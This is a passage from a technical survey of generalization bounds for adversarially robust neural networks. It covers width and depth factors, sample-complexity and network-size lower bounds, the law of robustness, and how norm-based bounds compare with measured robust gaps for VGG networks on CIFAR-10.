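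The 2024 paper concludes that standard and robust generalization have nearly identical complexity. This is correct for the first version of the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which also uses the entrywise ℓ1 norm. Their later version replaces this norm with the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the rows, which is h instead of h^(3/2) for the dense orthogonal matrices. The two versions therefore differ by a factor of √h for these matrices, or 32 in the example, though Xiao and colleagues call the difference relatively minor. Their method does not extend to the later version because that version uses a cover adapted to the training inputs.

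Their 2026 paper describes the parameter-counting bound as comparable to the standard one in its dependence on network size, based on a comparison of h√(l log l) with the range from l^(3/2) to l^(3/2)h in the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. But the parameter-counting bound multiplies this factor by a product of Frobenius norms, while the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky uses spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues' bound also uses Frobenius norms, and the parameter-counting bound is larger by the factor of h√(log l) noted earlier.

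### Removing the depth

For unattacked networks, Golowich and colleagues can also remove the explicit dependence on depth, but the bound then decreases more slowly with n. Their argument relies on the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. This ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 only for rank-one matrices, whose outputs all lie on a line.

Suppose the Frobenius norms of all layers multiply to at most M and their spectral norms to at least Γ. The ratios of Frobenius norm to spectral norm then multiply to at most M/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). If r is large, this bound is close to 1, and replacing that layer's weight matrix with a rank-one matrix changes the network's output only slightly. The later layers' input then depends on a single number, so these layers compute a function of one variable with bounded slope. The complexity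 of the class of all such functions does not depend on the number of layers.

The resulting bound replaces √l with a factor of order n^(1/4) (ln n)^(3/4) √(ln(M/Γ)) whenever that factor is smaller. With constants set to 1, ln(M/Γ) = 1 and 50,000 examples, the factor is smaller only in networks with more than about 8,000 layers. It is never smaller for the dense orthogonal matrices, for which ln(M/Γ) is proportional to l.

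This argument also works under attack, because replacing the matrix has a small effect at every input of bounded norm, including attacked ones. The intermediate adversarial example then lets us cover the lower layers and the function of one variable separately. If we count the parameters of the first r layers and choose the best r, the adversarial complexity is at most of order Q√h/n^(1/4), up to logarithms and a power of ln(M/Γ), with no factor for depth. This bound is smaller than Q only if h is below about √n. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, since √n is about 224 and the input layer alone has width 3,072.

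So we can avoid the explicit depth factor under attack, at least when M/Γ stays bounded and we accept the slower rate. Whether we can avoid it at the rate 1/√n is open. For unattacked networks, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) studies a different family of deep function classes and also finds only a mild dependence on depth. Up to logarithms, this dependence is at most √l or l in almost all cases, depending on a parameter of the class.

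### Lower bounds that contain the width

A lower bound from embedded linear functions cannot include a width factor, because a very narrow network can compute those functions. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same method without attacks, with networks of width 2 that each compute a multiple of one coordinate. A lower bound that grows with width requires different units to fit the noise on different examples.

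Golowich and colleagues do this for networks with limits on a Schatten norm, which is the ℓp norm of a matrix's singular values. The Frobenius norm is the case p = 2 and the spectral norm is the case p = ∞. Their lower bound contains the factor

h^max{0, 1/2 − 1/p},

which is √h for the spectral norm and 1 for the Frobenius norm.

A single diagonal matrix shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the n examples are divided equally among h coordinate axes, at distance B from the origin. If the Schatten norm is at most M, each of the h diagonal entries can be ±M/h^(1/p). The n/h random signs on one axis typically sum to about √(n/h) in absolute value, and the matrix entry for that axis can be given the sign that makes its contribution positive. Together the axes contribute about h · √(n/h) · BM/h^(1/p) to the signed sum. Dividing by n gives BM h^(1/2−1/p)/√n. For p below 2, using only one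 axis gives a larger value.

For deeper networks, Golowich and colleagues use an activation that does not act on each coordinate separately. But ReLUs are enough under spectral-norm limits s_1, …, s_l. The first l − 1 layers can be multiples of the identity matrix, which only rescale the examples because no coordinate is negative, and the last layer sets the signs.

This lower bound also holds under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε. Let the loss be the largest of the h outputs, and let S = s_1⋯s_l. Suppose one axis has no examples and its entry in the last matrix is positive. Without an attack, an example has loss SB if its axis has a positive sign and 0 otherwise. The attack raises these losses to S(B + ε) and Sε, so their difference is still SB. For large h, the complexity of the worst-case losses is therefore at least about 0.35 SB√(h/n).

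For a network with h hidden units and h outputs, a bound that uses only spectral norms needs a factor of √h, even under adversarial attack. With ten output classes, the construction behind this result gives a factor of only √10.

Networks with one output can also need a width factor, depending on the limits imposed. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units with biases, where at most k units have a positive output on any input. W limits the product of each unit's weight norm and the largest absolute output weight, and R limits the input norm. Without attacks, if n is at least h/k and the dimension is large enough, the worst-case complexity is of order WR√(hk/n), up to a factor of (ln(2n))^(3/2) and a separate term for the biases.

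Their lower bound divides the units into about h/k groups that respond to different inputs. This is impossible if all biases are zero and at most k units can be active at any input in the ball of radius R. For almost every x, each nonzero unit is then active at x or −x, so there are at most 2k such units, and the bound no longer depends on the width. Biases of about 0.87WR or more make the construction possible again, because each group can then respond only to a small cap of the ball around its own direction.

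The construction with caps also works under an ℓ2 attack. Each example has label +1 and lies at distance R − ε from the origin, in the direction of one cap. If a group has positive output weights, the attacker cannot lower its score below 0. For a group with negative output weights, the attacker can move the example to the edge of the ball, where the score is −0.13kWR. The attacker cannot reach any other cap when ε is below 0.73R, so the two choices of sign still give scores at least 0.13kWR apart. The lower bound of order WR√(hk/n) therefore holds with a smaller constant.

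This example does not show that bounds with Frobenius norms need a width factor. When all h units are at their limit, the product of the Frobenius norms is hW, which exceeds W√(hk) and so already accounts for the width.

For unattacked networks with one hidden layer, the problem of width is nearly solved. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) measures how far training moves each hidden unit's weights from their starting values, multiplies this distance by the unit's absolute output weights, and sums the products. The paper's upper bound depends on width only through a logarithm, and the paper reports a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. The guarantees were below 1 for heavily overparameterized networks. The upper bound also contains the hidden units' initial outputs on the training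 inputs, which are no longer fixed under attack, so the result does not carry over directly.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) varied the width and depth of networks trained on MNIST, starting from 4 layers and a width of 1,024, with ten runs for each attack radius. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with either width or depth. The experiment covers only the networks that training finds, so the complexity of the whole class of networks could still depend on both.

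### Which factors have matching lower bounds

The table summarizes these results. Each entry is a factor that multiplies the norm product times the size of the attacked inputs, divided by √n. The entries omit constants and logarithms of n, and attacks are ℓ2 unless noted otherwise. In the last two rows, a/s is the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the spectral norm, and W and R replace the norm product and the input size.

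| Class | Factor | Best upper bound | Lower bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, Frobenius limits | Width | None | None | Not necessary |
| One hidden layer, Frobenius limits | Input dimension | √d | None | Open |
| Deep, Frobenius limits | Norm product and B + ε | Proportional | Proportional | Necessary for scores |
| Deep, Frobenius limits, ℓ∞ attack | √d from converting norms | √d | √d | Necessary for scores |
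| Deep, Frobenius limits | Width and depth | h√(l log l) or √h · l^(3/2) | None | Open |
| Deep, spectral limits only | Width | h | √h with h outputs | Partly necessary |
| Deep, spectral and ℓ1 limits | Width and depth | l^(3/2) · a/s | None | Open |
| One hidden layer, limit W per unit, k active | Width | √(hk), proved without attack | √(hk), also under attack | Necessary |

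## Lower bounds on the data and network size that robust learning needs

The results in this section give lower bounds on the number of samples, the number of parameters or the steepness of the learned function. A large adversarial complexity does not show that every learner fails, because a learner can avoid the worst functions in the class or, as Montasser and colleagues showed, return a function from outside it.

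### How many samples a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have typical size 1. The noise is much larger, with s of order d^(1/4).

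Ordinary classification needs only one example (x, y). The linear classifier with weights w = yx gives new examples a signed score with mean about d and standard deviation about s²√d. If s² is a small enough multiple of √d, the error is below 1%.

An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights are mostly noise, so ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8sd, and the attack cancels the mean score once ε exceeds about 1.25/s. Averaging y_i x_i over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier withstands the attack when n is at least of order ε²s², or ε²√d. For ε up to ¼, Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples reduce the robust error to 1%.

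They also prove that no learner, linear or not, can do much better. If θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learner has an expected robust error of almost ½.

In the proof, θ given the sample is normally distributed around a vector z, the average of y_i x_i multiplied by n/(n + s²). New positive examples are then normal around z, and new negative examples are normal around −z with the same spread. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The largest coordinate of z is about √(2 ln d) · √(n/(n + s²)), which stays below ε until n reaches about ε²s²/(2 ln d). The attacker needs only the training data to compute z, so the same shift works against every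 learner.

Robust learning needs only modestly more examples than ordinary learning at the dimension of CIFAR-10, d = 3,072. If ε = ¼ and the noise level gives an ordinary error of 1% after one example, averaging five examples is enough for a robust error of 1%. The lower bound is uninformative at this dimension. It guarantees a robust error of at least 25% after one example only when d exceeds roughly 800,000.

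The increase from one example to √d does not come from an increase in complexity either, because uniform convergence at a margin of √d takes order √d examples even without an attack. A classifier with weights θ/√d typically has this margin. As long as n is below about s², another unit vector, orthogonal to θ, also has a margin of about √d on every training example, but its error on new examples is ½. This vector points along the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label. One example suffices for ordinary classification because the learner w = yx avoids these bad classifiers.

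### When the extra samples are unnecessary

The number of examples needed depends on the data distribution. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate x_j is +1 or −1 and equals yθ_j with probability ½ + τ, where θ_j is also ±1. For τ of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough to learn a classifier that is accurate on unperturbed data. Linear classifiers need order ε²d/log d examples to withstand an attack with ε below 3τ, which is again about √d when ε is close to that limit. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes every ℓ∞ attack with ε < 1.

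On MNIST, where images are almost black and white, a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robust accuracy. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The extra examples also do not have to be labeled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data (2019)* proves that in the Gaussian model, one labeled example and enough unlabeled ones are sufficient to learn a robust classifier. The unlabeled inputs vary most along the direction of θ, so they identify θ up to its sign, and the labeled example determines the sign.

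### Networks of exponential size

Li, Jin and colleagues limit the number of parameters instead in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022). They assume that points with different labels are at least a distance Δ apart, so a robust classifier exists for any attack radius ε below Δ/2. For n training points in the d-dimensional unit ball, a fixed Δ and ε < Δ/4, they construct a ReLU network with about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, that makes no errors on the attacked training set. But robust accuracy on new data can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even if a hyperplane separates the unattacked classes.

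For an ℓ∞ attack, the construction places a grid on the first d − 1 coordinates, with K = ⌊1/Δ⌋ values per coordinate. Each of the K^(d−1) grid positions holds one data point with an arbitrary label. The point's last coordinate is slightly above ½ if the label is +1 and slightly below ½ if it is −1. The hyperplane where the last coordinate equals ½ separates the classes, but even a weak attacker can move every point onto it. Only the grid position then distinguishes the points, so a robust classifier must store the label for each position.

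Suppose that, for every labeling, some network with P parameters succeeds. A single network with order P³ parameters can then reproduce any of these networks, so its VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most roughly as the square of its number of parameters, so P must be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). A counting argument extends the result to classifiers that fail on a small constant share of the points. The result also holds for non-uniform data distributions that give every region at least μ_0 times its uniform probability, in which case the robust error is at least a constant times μ_0.

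With K = 2 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10^154 parameters. The construction also requires exponentially many examples. If the labels are random, the training data contain no information about the labels at unseen grid positions, so every learner has an expected robust error of at least ½ there, however large its network. Photographs may be much easier because their labels follow regular patterns.

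Real data may also lie near a surface of much lower dimension k, called a manifold. For suitably regular manifolds, Li and colleagues reduce the sufficient network size to

( √d / (Δ/2 − ε) )^O(k log d),

up to logarithms, where Δ is now an ℓ∞ distance. They also prove that, on any compact manifold with nonnegative Ricci curvature (a condition that spheres satisfy), some pair of classes requires at least order (Δ√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters. This lower bound grows exponentially with k only if Δ is below √(k/d). For MNIST, with k ≈ 10 and d = 784, that limit is 0.11, but withstanding an attack of ε = 0.1 requires Δ > 0.2. The bound is then below one parameter, apart from its constant.

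Both lower bounds concern the error of the best network of a given size. This error produces a generalization gap when the network is large enough to fit the training set robustly but too small to store the whole grid.

### Robust memorization

Without an attack, a ReLU network of constant width with about √n parameters can fit any labels on n distinct points. Robust memorization requires the output to stay correct throughout a ball of radius ε around each training point. Its difficulty depends on ε and Δ only through the ratio κ = 2ε/Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, because rescaling the first layer's weights can offset any rescaling of the data.

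Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) prove in *The Cost of Robustness* that for some dataset, the first hidden layer needs at least κ² min{n − 1, d} units under an ℓ2 attack. For n = d + 1, the dataset consists of the standard basis vectors e_1, …, e_d with one label and the origin with the other. Here Δ = 1 and ε = κ/2.

If the first layer has m units, its weight matrix sends a subspace of at least d − m dimensions to zero, so the network gives the same output at any two inputs whose difference lies in that subspace. The differences between attacked versions of e_j and attacked versions of the origin fill a ball of radius κ around e_j, so every e_j must be at least κ away from the subspace. The squared distances from e_1, …, e_d to the subspace add up to at most m, so one of them is at most m/d, and therefore κ² ≤ m/d.

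A layer with m units has at least md weights, so the width bound also gives a bound on the number of parameters. Kim and colleagues add a bound from the VC dimension and give constructions for every κ. The table omits constants, logarithms and the d parameters needed to connect even one unit to the input.

| Ratio κ | Parameters that suffice | Parameters that some dataset needs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | √n |
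| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) κ^(1/2) | √n |
| Above 1/(5√d) | n d² κ⁴ | κ² d min{n, d} + √n · min{1/√(1 − κ²), √d} |

In the middle row, the network may fail on an arbitrarily small share of each ball. Robustness to very weak attacks thus doesn't require a larger network, but for CIFAR-10 the last row already applies from κ = 0.0036. At κ = ½, with n = 50,000, the width bound gives a minimum of 768 units and 2.4 million parameters, while the construction uses about 3 × 10^10 parameters. For n > d, the required width is known up to logarithmic factors, because the construction has width of order κ²d.

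Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, appear to need far less width. They show that a width of order log n is necessary and sufficient if the attack radius is not to shrink as n grows. But this treats d as fixed. For ℓ2 attacks, their construction with width k requires

ε/Δ ≤ n^(−2/(k−6)) / (8√(ed)),

where e ≈ 2.718. This keeps κ below 0.16/√d, where the width bound of Kim and colleagues is less than one unit. The lower bound of Egosi and colleagues contains the large constant 2,416, and for 50,000 points it excludes only widths 1 and 2.

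### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy labels also forces a function to be steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider labels in [−1, 1] whose variance given the input averages v > 0. No predictor can have an expected squared error below v on new data, so a training error of v − η means that the function has fitted some of the noise. For a class with P parameters of polynomial size, they prove that with high probability every function that does this has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order

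(η/√v) · √(nd/P),

up to logarithms. Keeping L constant therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as equations to satisfy.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on most of the data. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L then fits random labels on n points in d dimensions with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with P parameters contains about e^P noticeably different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the labels unless L² is at least of order nd/P.

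For a network of depth l, the argument gives a lower bound of √(nd/(lP)), because the effect of small weight changes can grow at every layer. If the product of the spectral norms is at most S, with norms below 1 counted as 1, Bubeck and Sellke replace l with ln S. Depth then affects the bound almost entirely through the number of weights, as in the parameter-counting bound on adversarial complexity.

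Later papers relax the assumptions:

- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound of order η√(n/P) for any distribution on a bounded set. Without any limit on the class, they get ηn^(1/d), but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also show that for every learner there is a distribution on which learning a function with constant L and good accuracy takes exponentially many samples in d.
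- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves a bound of order η√(n/h), up to a logarithm, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of width h. The weights can be of any size because each unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Each bend is therefore at most 2L. Bubeck and Sellke show that unbounded weights can break the law for three layers.
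- von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace L with the average distance to the decision boundary, since rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but not its decisions. For finite classes they again find that fitting noisy labels with a large average distance takes about nd parameters, where P is the logarithm of the class size.
- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the law to weaker concentration, uneven mixtures, vector outputs and dependent samples from a Markov chain.

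### From overfitting to a robust gap

The law relates training error to steepness, and Bubeck and Sellke call its connection with robust generalization a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* studies this connection for squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. Its overfitting assumption is that the training error without an attack is at most v − η. An attack changes the output by at most Lε, so the attacked training error is at most (√(v − η) + Lε)². The error on new data is at least v with or without an attack, and therefore

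robust gap ≥ v − (√(v − η) + Lε)².

The opening section's condition that Lε be small enough is therefore Lε < √v − √(v − η). This is restrictive because, if the function exactly fits two training points with labels +1 and −1 at distance Δ, then L is at least 2/Δ and Lε is at least κ. For v = 0.04, the theorem can then apply only to attacks with κ < 0.2. An adversarially trained network does not need this condition if its attacked training error is at most v − η, because its robust gap is then at least η.

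The upper bound uses the highest and lowest values of f within the attack radius of x. Both are L-Lipschitz functions of x, and the worst squared loss is the larger of their two losses. The complexity of the attacked losses is therefore at most 8 times the standard complexity of all L-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1]. For d ≥ 3 and inputs in a region of fixed diameter, this gives a robust gap of at most order (1 + L)n^(−1/d), plus a confidence term. The paper concludes that overfitting still requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues found without an attack.

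A second version covers only functions whose mean squared robust loss is at most r. Its lower bound on L also depends on ε and √(r/n). The paper presents this as a change in the order of the law, but the dependence on ε comes from the proof and does not show that an attack changes how steep these functions must be. The overfitting assumption does not involve the attack, and the same functions also satisfy the theorem with ε = 0, which gives a larger lower bound on L.

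### Consequences for width and depth factors

None of these results shows that a norm-based bound needs a factor of width or depth. Showing this would require networks whose ability to fit noise exceeds the norm product times the attacked input size, divided by √n, by a factor that grows with width or depth. The lower bounds on network size and steepness instead limit what small or smooth networks can fit. The memorization constructions show what networks can fit, but they don't limit the norm product.

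An example shows why the norms matter. Take n ≤ d orthogonal inputs of length 1 with arbitrary labels y_i = ±1. The linear classifier with weights Σ y_i x_i fits them all and has L = √n. So does the network

f(x) = Σ 2y_i ReLU(⟨x_i, x⟩ − ½),

which has n hidden units. At most three units are active at any point of the unit ball, so L is at most 2√3 ≈ 3.5 there. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 changes the scores by at most 0.4, so the network still fits every label under attack.

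A complexity bound that used L instead of the norm product would need a factor of order √h, because networks of width h = n can fit any labels with L below 3.5. But the two weight matrices in these networks have spectral norms 1 and 2√n. Their product divided by √n is 2, which is large enough to allow a perfect fit to noise without a width factor. With Frobenius norms, the product is 2n, which allows this fit by a wider margin.

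## How large the bounds are beside measured robust gaps

For networks trained on standard image data, the best-documented upper bounds on adversarial complexity exceed the measured robust gaps by at least 14 orders of magnitude. The same experiments also suggest why robust gaps are larger than ordinary ones, but only part of that explanation is sound.

### The VGG experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 VGG networks, which are convolutional networks with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes. They compared standard with adversarial training. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data and divided the learning rate by ten after 100 and 150 passes. The ℓ∞ attack had radius 8/255 and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps that raise the loss, with 20 steps in training and 40 in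 testing. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the true robust errors are at least as high as the measured ones.

The margin γ for each trained network is the 5th percentile of its margins on the training images, with attacked images used for the adversarially trained networks. The guarantee on the robust error is then 5% plus the complexity and confidence terms.

The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

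| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unattacked | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Unattacked | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The 0% gap is the case from the opening section where the network fails on every attacked image, so the test error cannot exceed the training error. The guarantee is also vacuous here, because it adds a complexity term to a training error that is already 100%. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside and try to explain the order of the other three gaps.

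### From norm products to sample sizes

The next table gives approximate ranges for CIFAR-10 across both training methods and training sets of 10,000 to 50,000 images. The last column is calculated from the theorem, using the smallest ratio in each row.

| Network | Product of Frobenius norms | Product divided by margin | Samples needed for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | About 10⁹ | 10³³ |
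| VGG-13 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10³⁵ |
| VGG-16 | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| VGG-19 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ |

On CIFAR-100 the products are even higher, up to about 10²² for VGG-19. The paper also gives a version of the bound for the (1,∞) norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of a matrix. This version removes the factor √d ≈ 55 for ℓ∞ attacks, but the norm products rise to about 10²¹ for VGG-16 and 10²⁴ or more for VGG-19, so the bound is much looser in practice.

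To get from norms to sample sizes, we need the constants in the theorem for several classes. With P weights in total and pixel values up to B_∞, the complexity term in the guarantee is

2 Rad_S(H̃) ≤ (96/√n) · √d (B_∞ + ε) · √(P ln(3l)) · M_1⋯M_l / γ.

For VGG-19, the attacked input size √d (B_∞ + ε) is about 57. The convolutional layers have about 20 million weights, which makes the next factor about 9,000. Together, all the factors multiplying the ratio of the norm product to the margin come to 4.9 × 10⁷/√n, or about 220,000 for 50,000 images. If that ratio is 10¹², the bound on the gap is 2 × 10¹⁷, while the measured gap is 0.589. Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, reducing it by a factor of k takes k² times as many samples.

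Xiao and colleagues admit that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice, and they call finding smaller ones an open problem, both with and without adversarial attacks. They write that the bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, but the plot they cite shows only the norms. With the other factors included, even the bound for VGG-11 is about 10¹⁴.

These figures may still be too low. The theorem is stated for fully connected networks, in which a layer can't stretch its input by a factor of more than the Frobenius norm of its weight matrix. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at many overlapping positions, so it can exceed the norm of its filter. A 3 × 3 filter with all entries equal to ⅓ has Frobenius norm 1, but it triples a constant image except at the edges. If the norms used in these figures are those of the filters, a valid bound for VGG-19 could need an extra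 factor of 3 for each of its 16 convolutional layers, or about 43 million in total.

Tightening the width and depth factors would not make the bound useful. Even if we drop every factor except the norm product, the margin and √n, the table's ratios still require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ samples. The norm product can't be removed from a bound on scores. For fully connected ReLU networks with the same norms, the lower bound from single ReLU units gives a score complexity, in units of the margin, of at least about 5% of the ratio at n = 50,000. For a ratio of 10⁹, that is 5 × 10⁷ margins.

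The problem also occurs without attacks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, evaluated the best Rademacher bounds of the time on ordinary ReLU networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and found the bounds vacuous. For VGG-19, the depth-dependent bound of Golowich and colleagues for unattacked networks is about as large as the ratio in the table.

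### Does a larger constant explain the larger gap?

Xiao and colleagues split each bound into two parts. One is the norm product divided by the margin, which they call W_std for standard training and W_adv for adversarial training. The other is a constant that doesn't depend on the training method:

C_std = B√l / √n

C_adv = (B + ε) h √(l log l) / √n

The paper then treats the standard gap of the standard network as roughly proportional to C_std W_std, the standard gap of the adversarially trained network as roughly proportional to C_std W_adv, and the robust gap of the adversarially trained network as roughly proportional to C_adv W_adv. Since C_adv > C_std and W_adv > W_std, the three products rank in the same order as the three gaps. The paper concludes that robust generalization is hard because adversarial training produces larger weights and because the constant C_adv is larger than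 C_std, which no training method can avoid.

The second reason does not hold up. The ratio of the constants is

C_adv / C_std = (1 + ε/B) · h · √(log l).

The paper counts the input as a layer, so h is at least 3,072. With l = 19 and B = 1, the ratio is about 5,400, but the measured gaps differ by a factor of only 58.90/26.34, or about 2.2. If the proportionality held exactly, a standard gap of 0.26 would imply a robust gap of about 1,400, although no gap can exceed 1. Using the 512 channels of the widest convolutional layers as the width still gives a ratio of about 900, and using all 65,536 outputs of the first layer gives over 100,000.

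Almost none of this ratio comes from the attack, since it is still about 5,300 at ε = 0. It remains large there because the two proofs use different methods and no lower bound for this class contains the factor h.

C_adv is larger than C_std by definition, whatever the data, and would be even if robust gaps were always smaller than standard ones. The order of the constants therefore can't show which gap is larger, even if the paper doesn't need their ratio. The gaps are in the opposite order for the standard network, whose robust gap is 0% and standard gap 10.45%, though that case is degenerate for the reason given above.

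*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with attack radii from 2/255 to 8/255. Late in training, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, a pattern known as robust overfitting. It was severe at the larger radii and much weaker at 2/255. The constant C_adv can't be responsible for this difference, because it rises by only 2.3% from 2/255 to 8/255.

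An earlier paper by the same lead author, *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023), also argues against the constant. It proves a robust bound that differs from its standard counterpart only in having B + ε instead of B, and concludes that the extra terms in other robust bounds are "solely due to mathematical issues" and do not contribute to poor robust generalization. If both bounds in the VGG analysis had come from this method, the ratio of constants would have been about 1.03.

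Their explanation is that adversarial training produces weights with a larger spectral complexity, a quantity built from the spectral and Frobenius norms. This could explain the increase from 10.45% to 26.34%, which compares two networks, but not the increase from 26.34% to 58.90%, because both of those gaps come from the same network with the same weights.

Only the margin remains. An attack lowers the margins, so the 5th percentile is lower on attacked training images than on unattacked ones, and a smaller γ makes the bound larger. The VGG analysis does not capture this difference because it uses the same W_adv, with the attacked margin, for both gaps of the adversarially trained network. To produce a factor of 2.2, the unattacked margin would have to be roughly twice the attacked one. This seems plausible, but Xiao and colleagues do not report the unattacked margins of these networks.

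### What the correlations show

The case for the weight norms is stronger. Adversarially trained networks had larger norm products than standard ones for all four architectures on both datasets. The comparison applies the same formula to both kinds of network, so the unequal proofs don't affect it. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, which forces training towards large weights that generalize poorly. They say that confirming this would take much larger experiments.

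They also adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 with and without weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training. For both networks, weight decay reduced the norm products and the robust gaps. So the bounds can help identify an intervention that works, even though their values are useless as guarantees.

In the comparison with and without weight decay, the norm products for VGG-16 span about three orders of magnitude, while the robust gaps all lie between roughly 58% and 70%. The norm products don't rank the architectures by gap size. VGG-19 has norm products at least a thousand times those of VGG-11, but its gaps are no larger. The paper attributes the differences between architectures to the number of parameters and compares only the two training methods within each architecture.

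Part of the fall in VGG-16's robust gap under stronger weight decay came from worse training performance rather than better performance on new images. The gap was smallest with weight decay between about 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³, but training error rose steadily over the range tested. From 6 × 10⁻³ upward, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the network failed on more than 5% of the attacked training images. At 9 × 10⁻³, training and test errors both reached 90%, the level of random guessing. The smallest norm value in this experiment was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training.

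Work on unattacked networks gives more reason for caution. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) tested 40 complexity measures on many trained networks and found that many norm-based measures were negatively correlated with the generalization gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter test to 24 measures, requiring each to predict the direction of change in the gap in every experimental setting, not just on average. None did, although some came close in most settings. Neither paper examined robust gaps, and a comparison of only two training methods is a much weaker test than either of theirs.

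### The PAC-Bayesian bound on the same architecture

A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to networks whose weights are drawn at random around the trained weights. The bound carries over to the trained network if small random changes to the weights rarely alter the output by much. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues evaluated their bound for VGG-19 on three datasets, alongside the earlier bound for unattacked networks that theirs extends. Their theorem is stated only up to a constant, so the orders of magnitude matter more than the exact values.

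| Dataset | Standard gap | Standard bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

For CIFAR-10, this bound is at least a million times smaller than the one computed above from Frobenius norms, mainly because a layer's spectral norm is usually well below its Frobenius norm. It is still vacuous, and bringing the robust bound below 1 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ samples for CIFAR-10 and 6 × 10¹³ for MNIST.

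Within each column, the bounds rise in the right order across datasets, and within each row the robust bound is larger than the standard one, as it should be. The bounds match the measured gaps less well when both the dataset and the type of gap change. The robust gap on MNIST (9.67%) and the standard gap on CIFAR-10 (9.21%) are almost equal, but the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 40,000 times the bound for MNIST. The robust gap on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the standard gap on CIFAR-100, yet its bound is nearly six times smaller.

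The sizes of the increases do not match either, since the bound grows more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST but the gap grows less. On MNIST, the robust bound is 2.4 times the standard bound and the gap grows by a factor of 8.6. On CIFAR-10, the bound grows by a factor of 45 and the gap by a factor of 5.6.

The table has no entry for an older PAC-Bayesian bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse, which Xiao and colleagues list as unavailable on all three datasets. The bound assumes the loss has a gradient norm of at least κ near every input, and it goes to infinity as κ goes to zero.

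### Smaller gaps in recent networks

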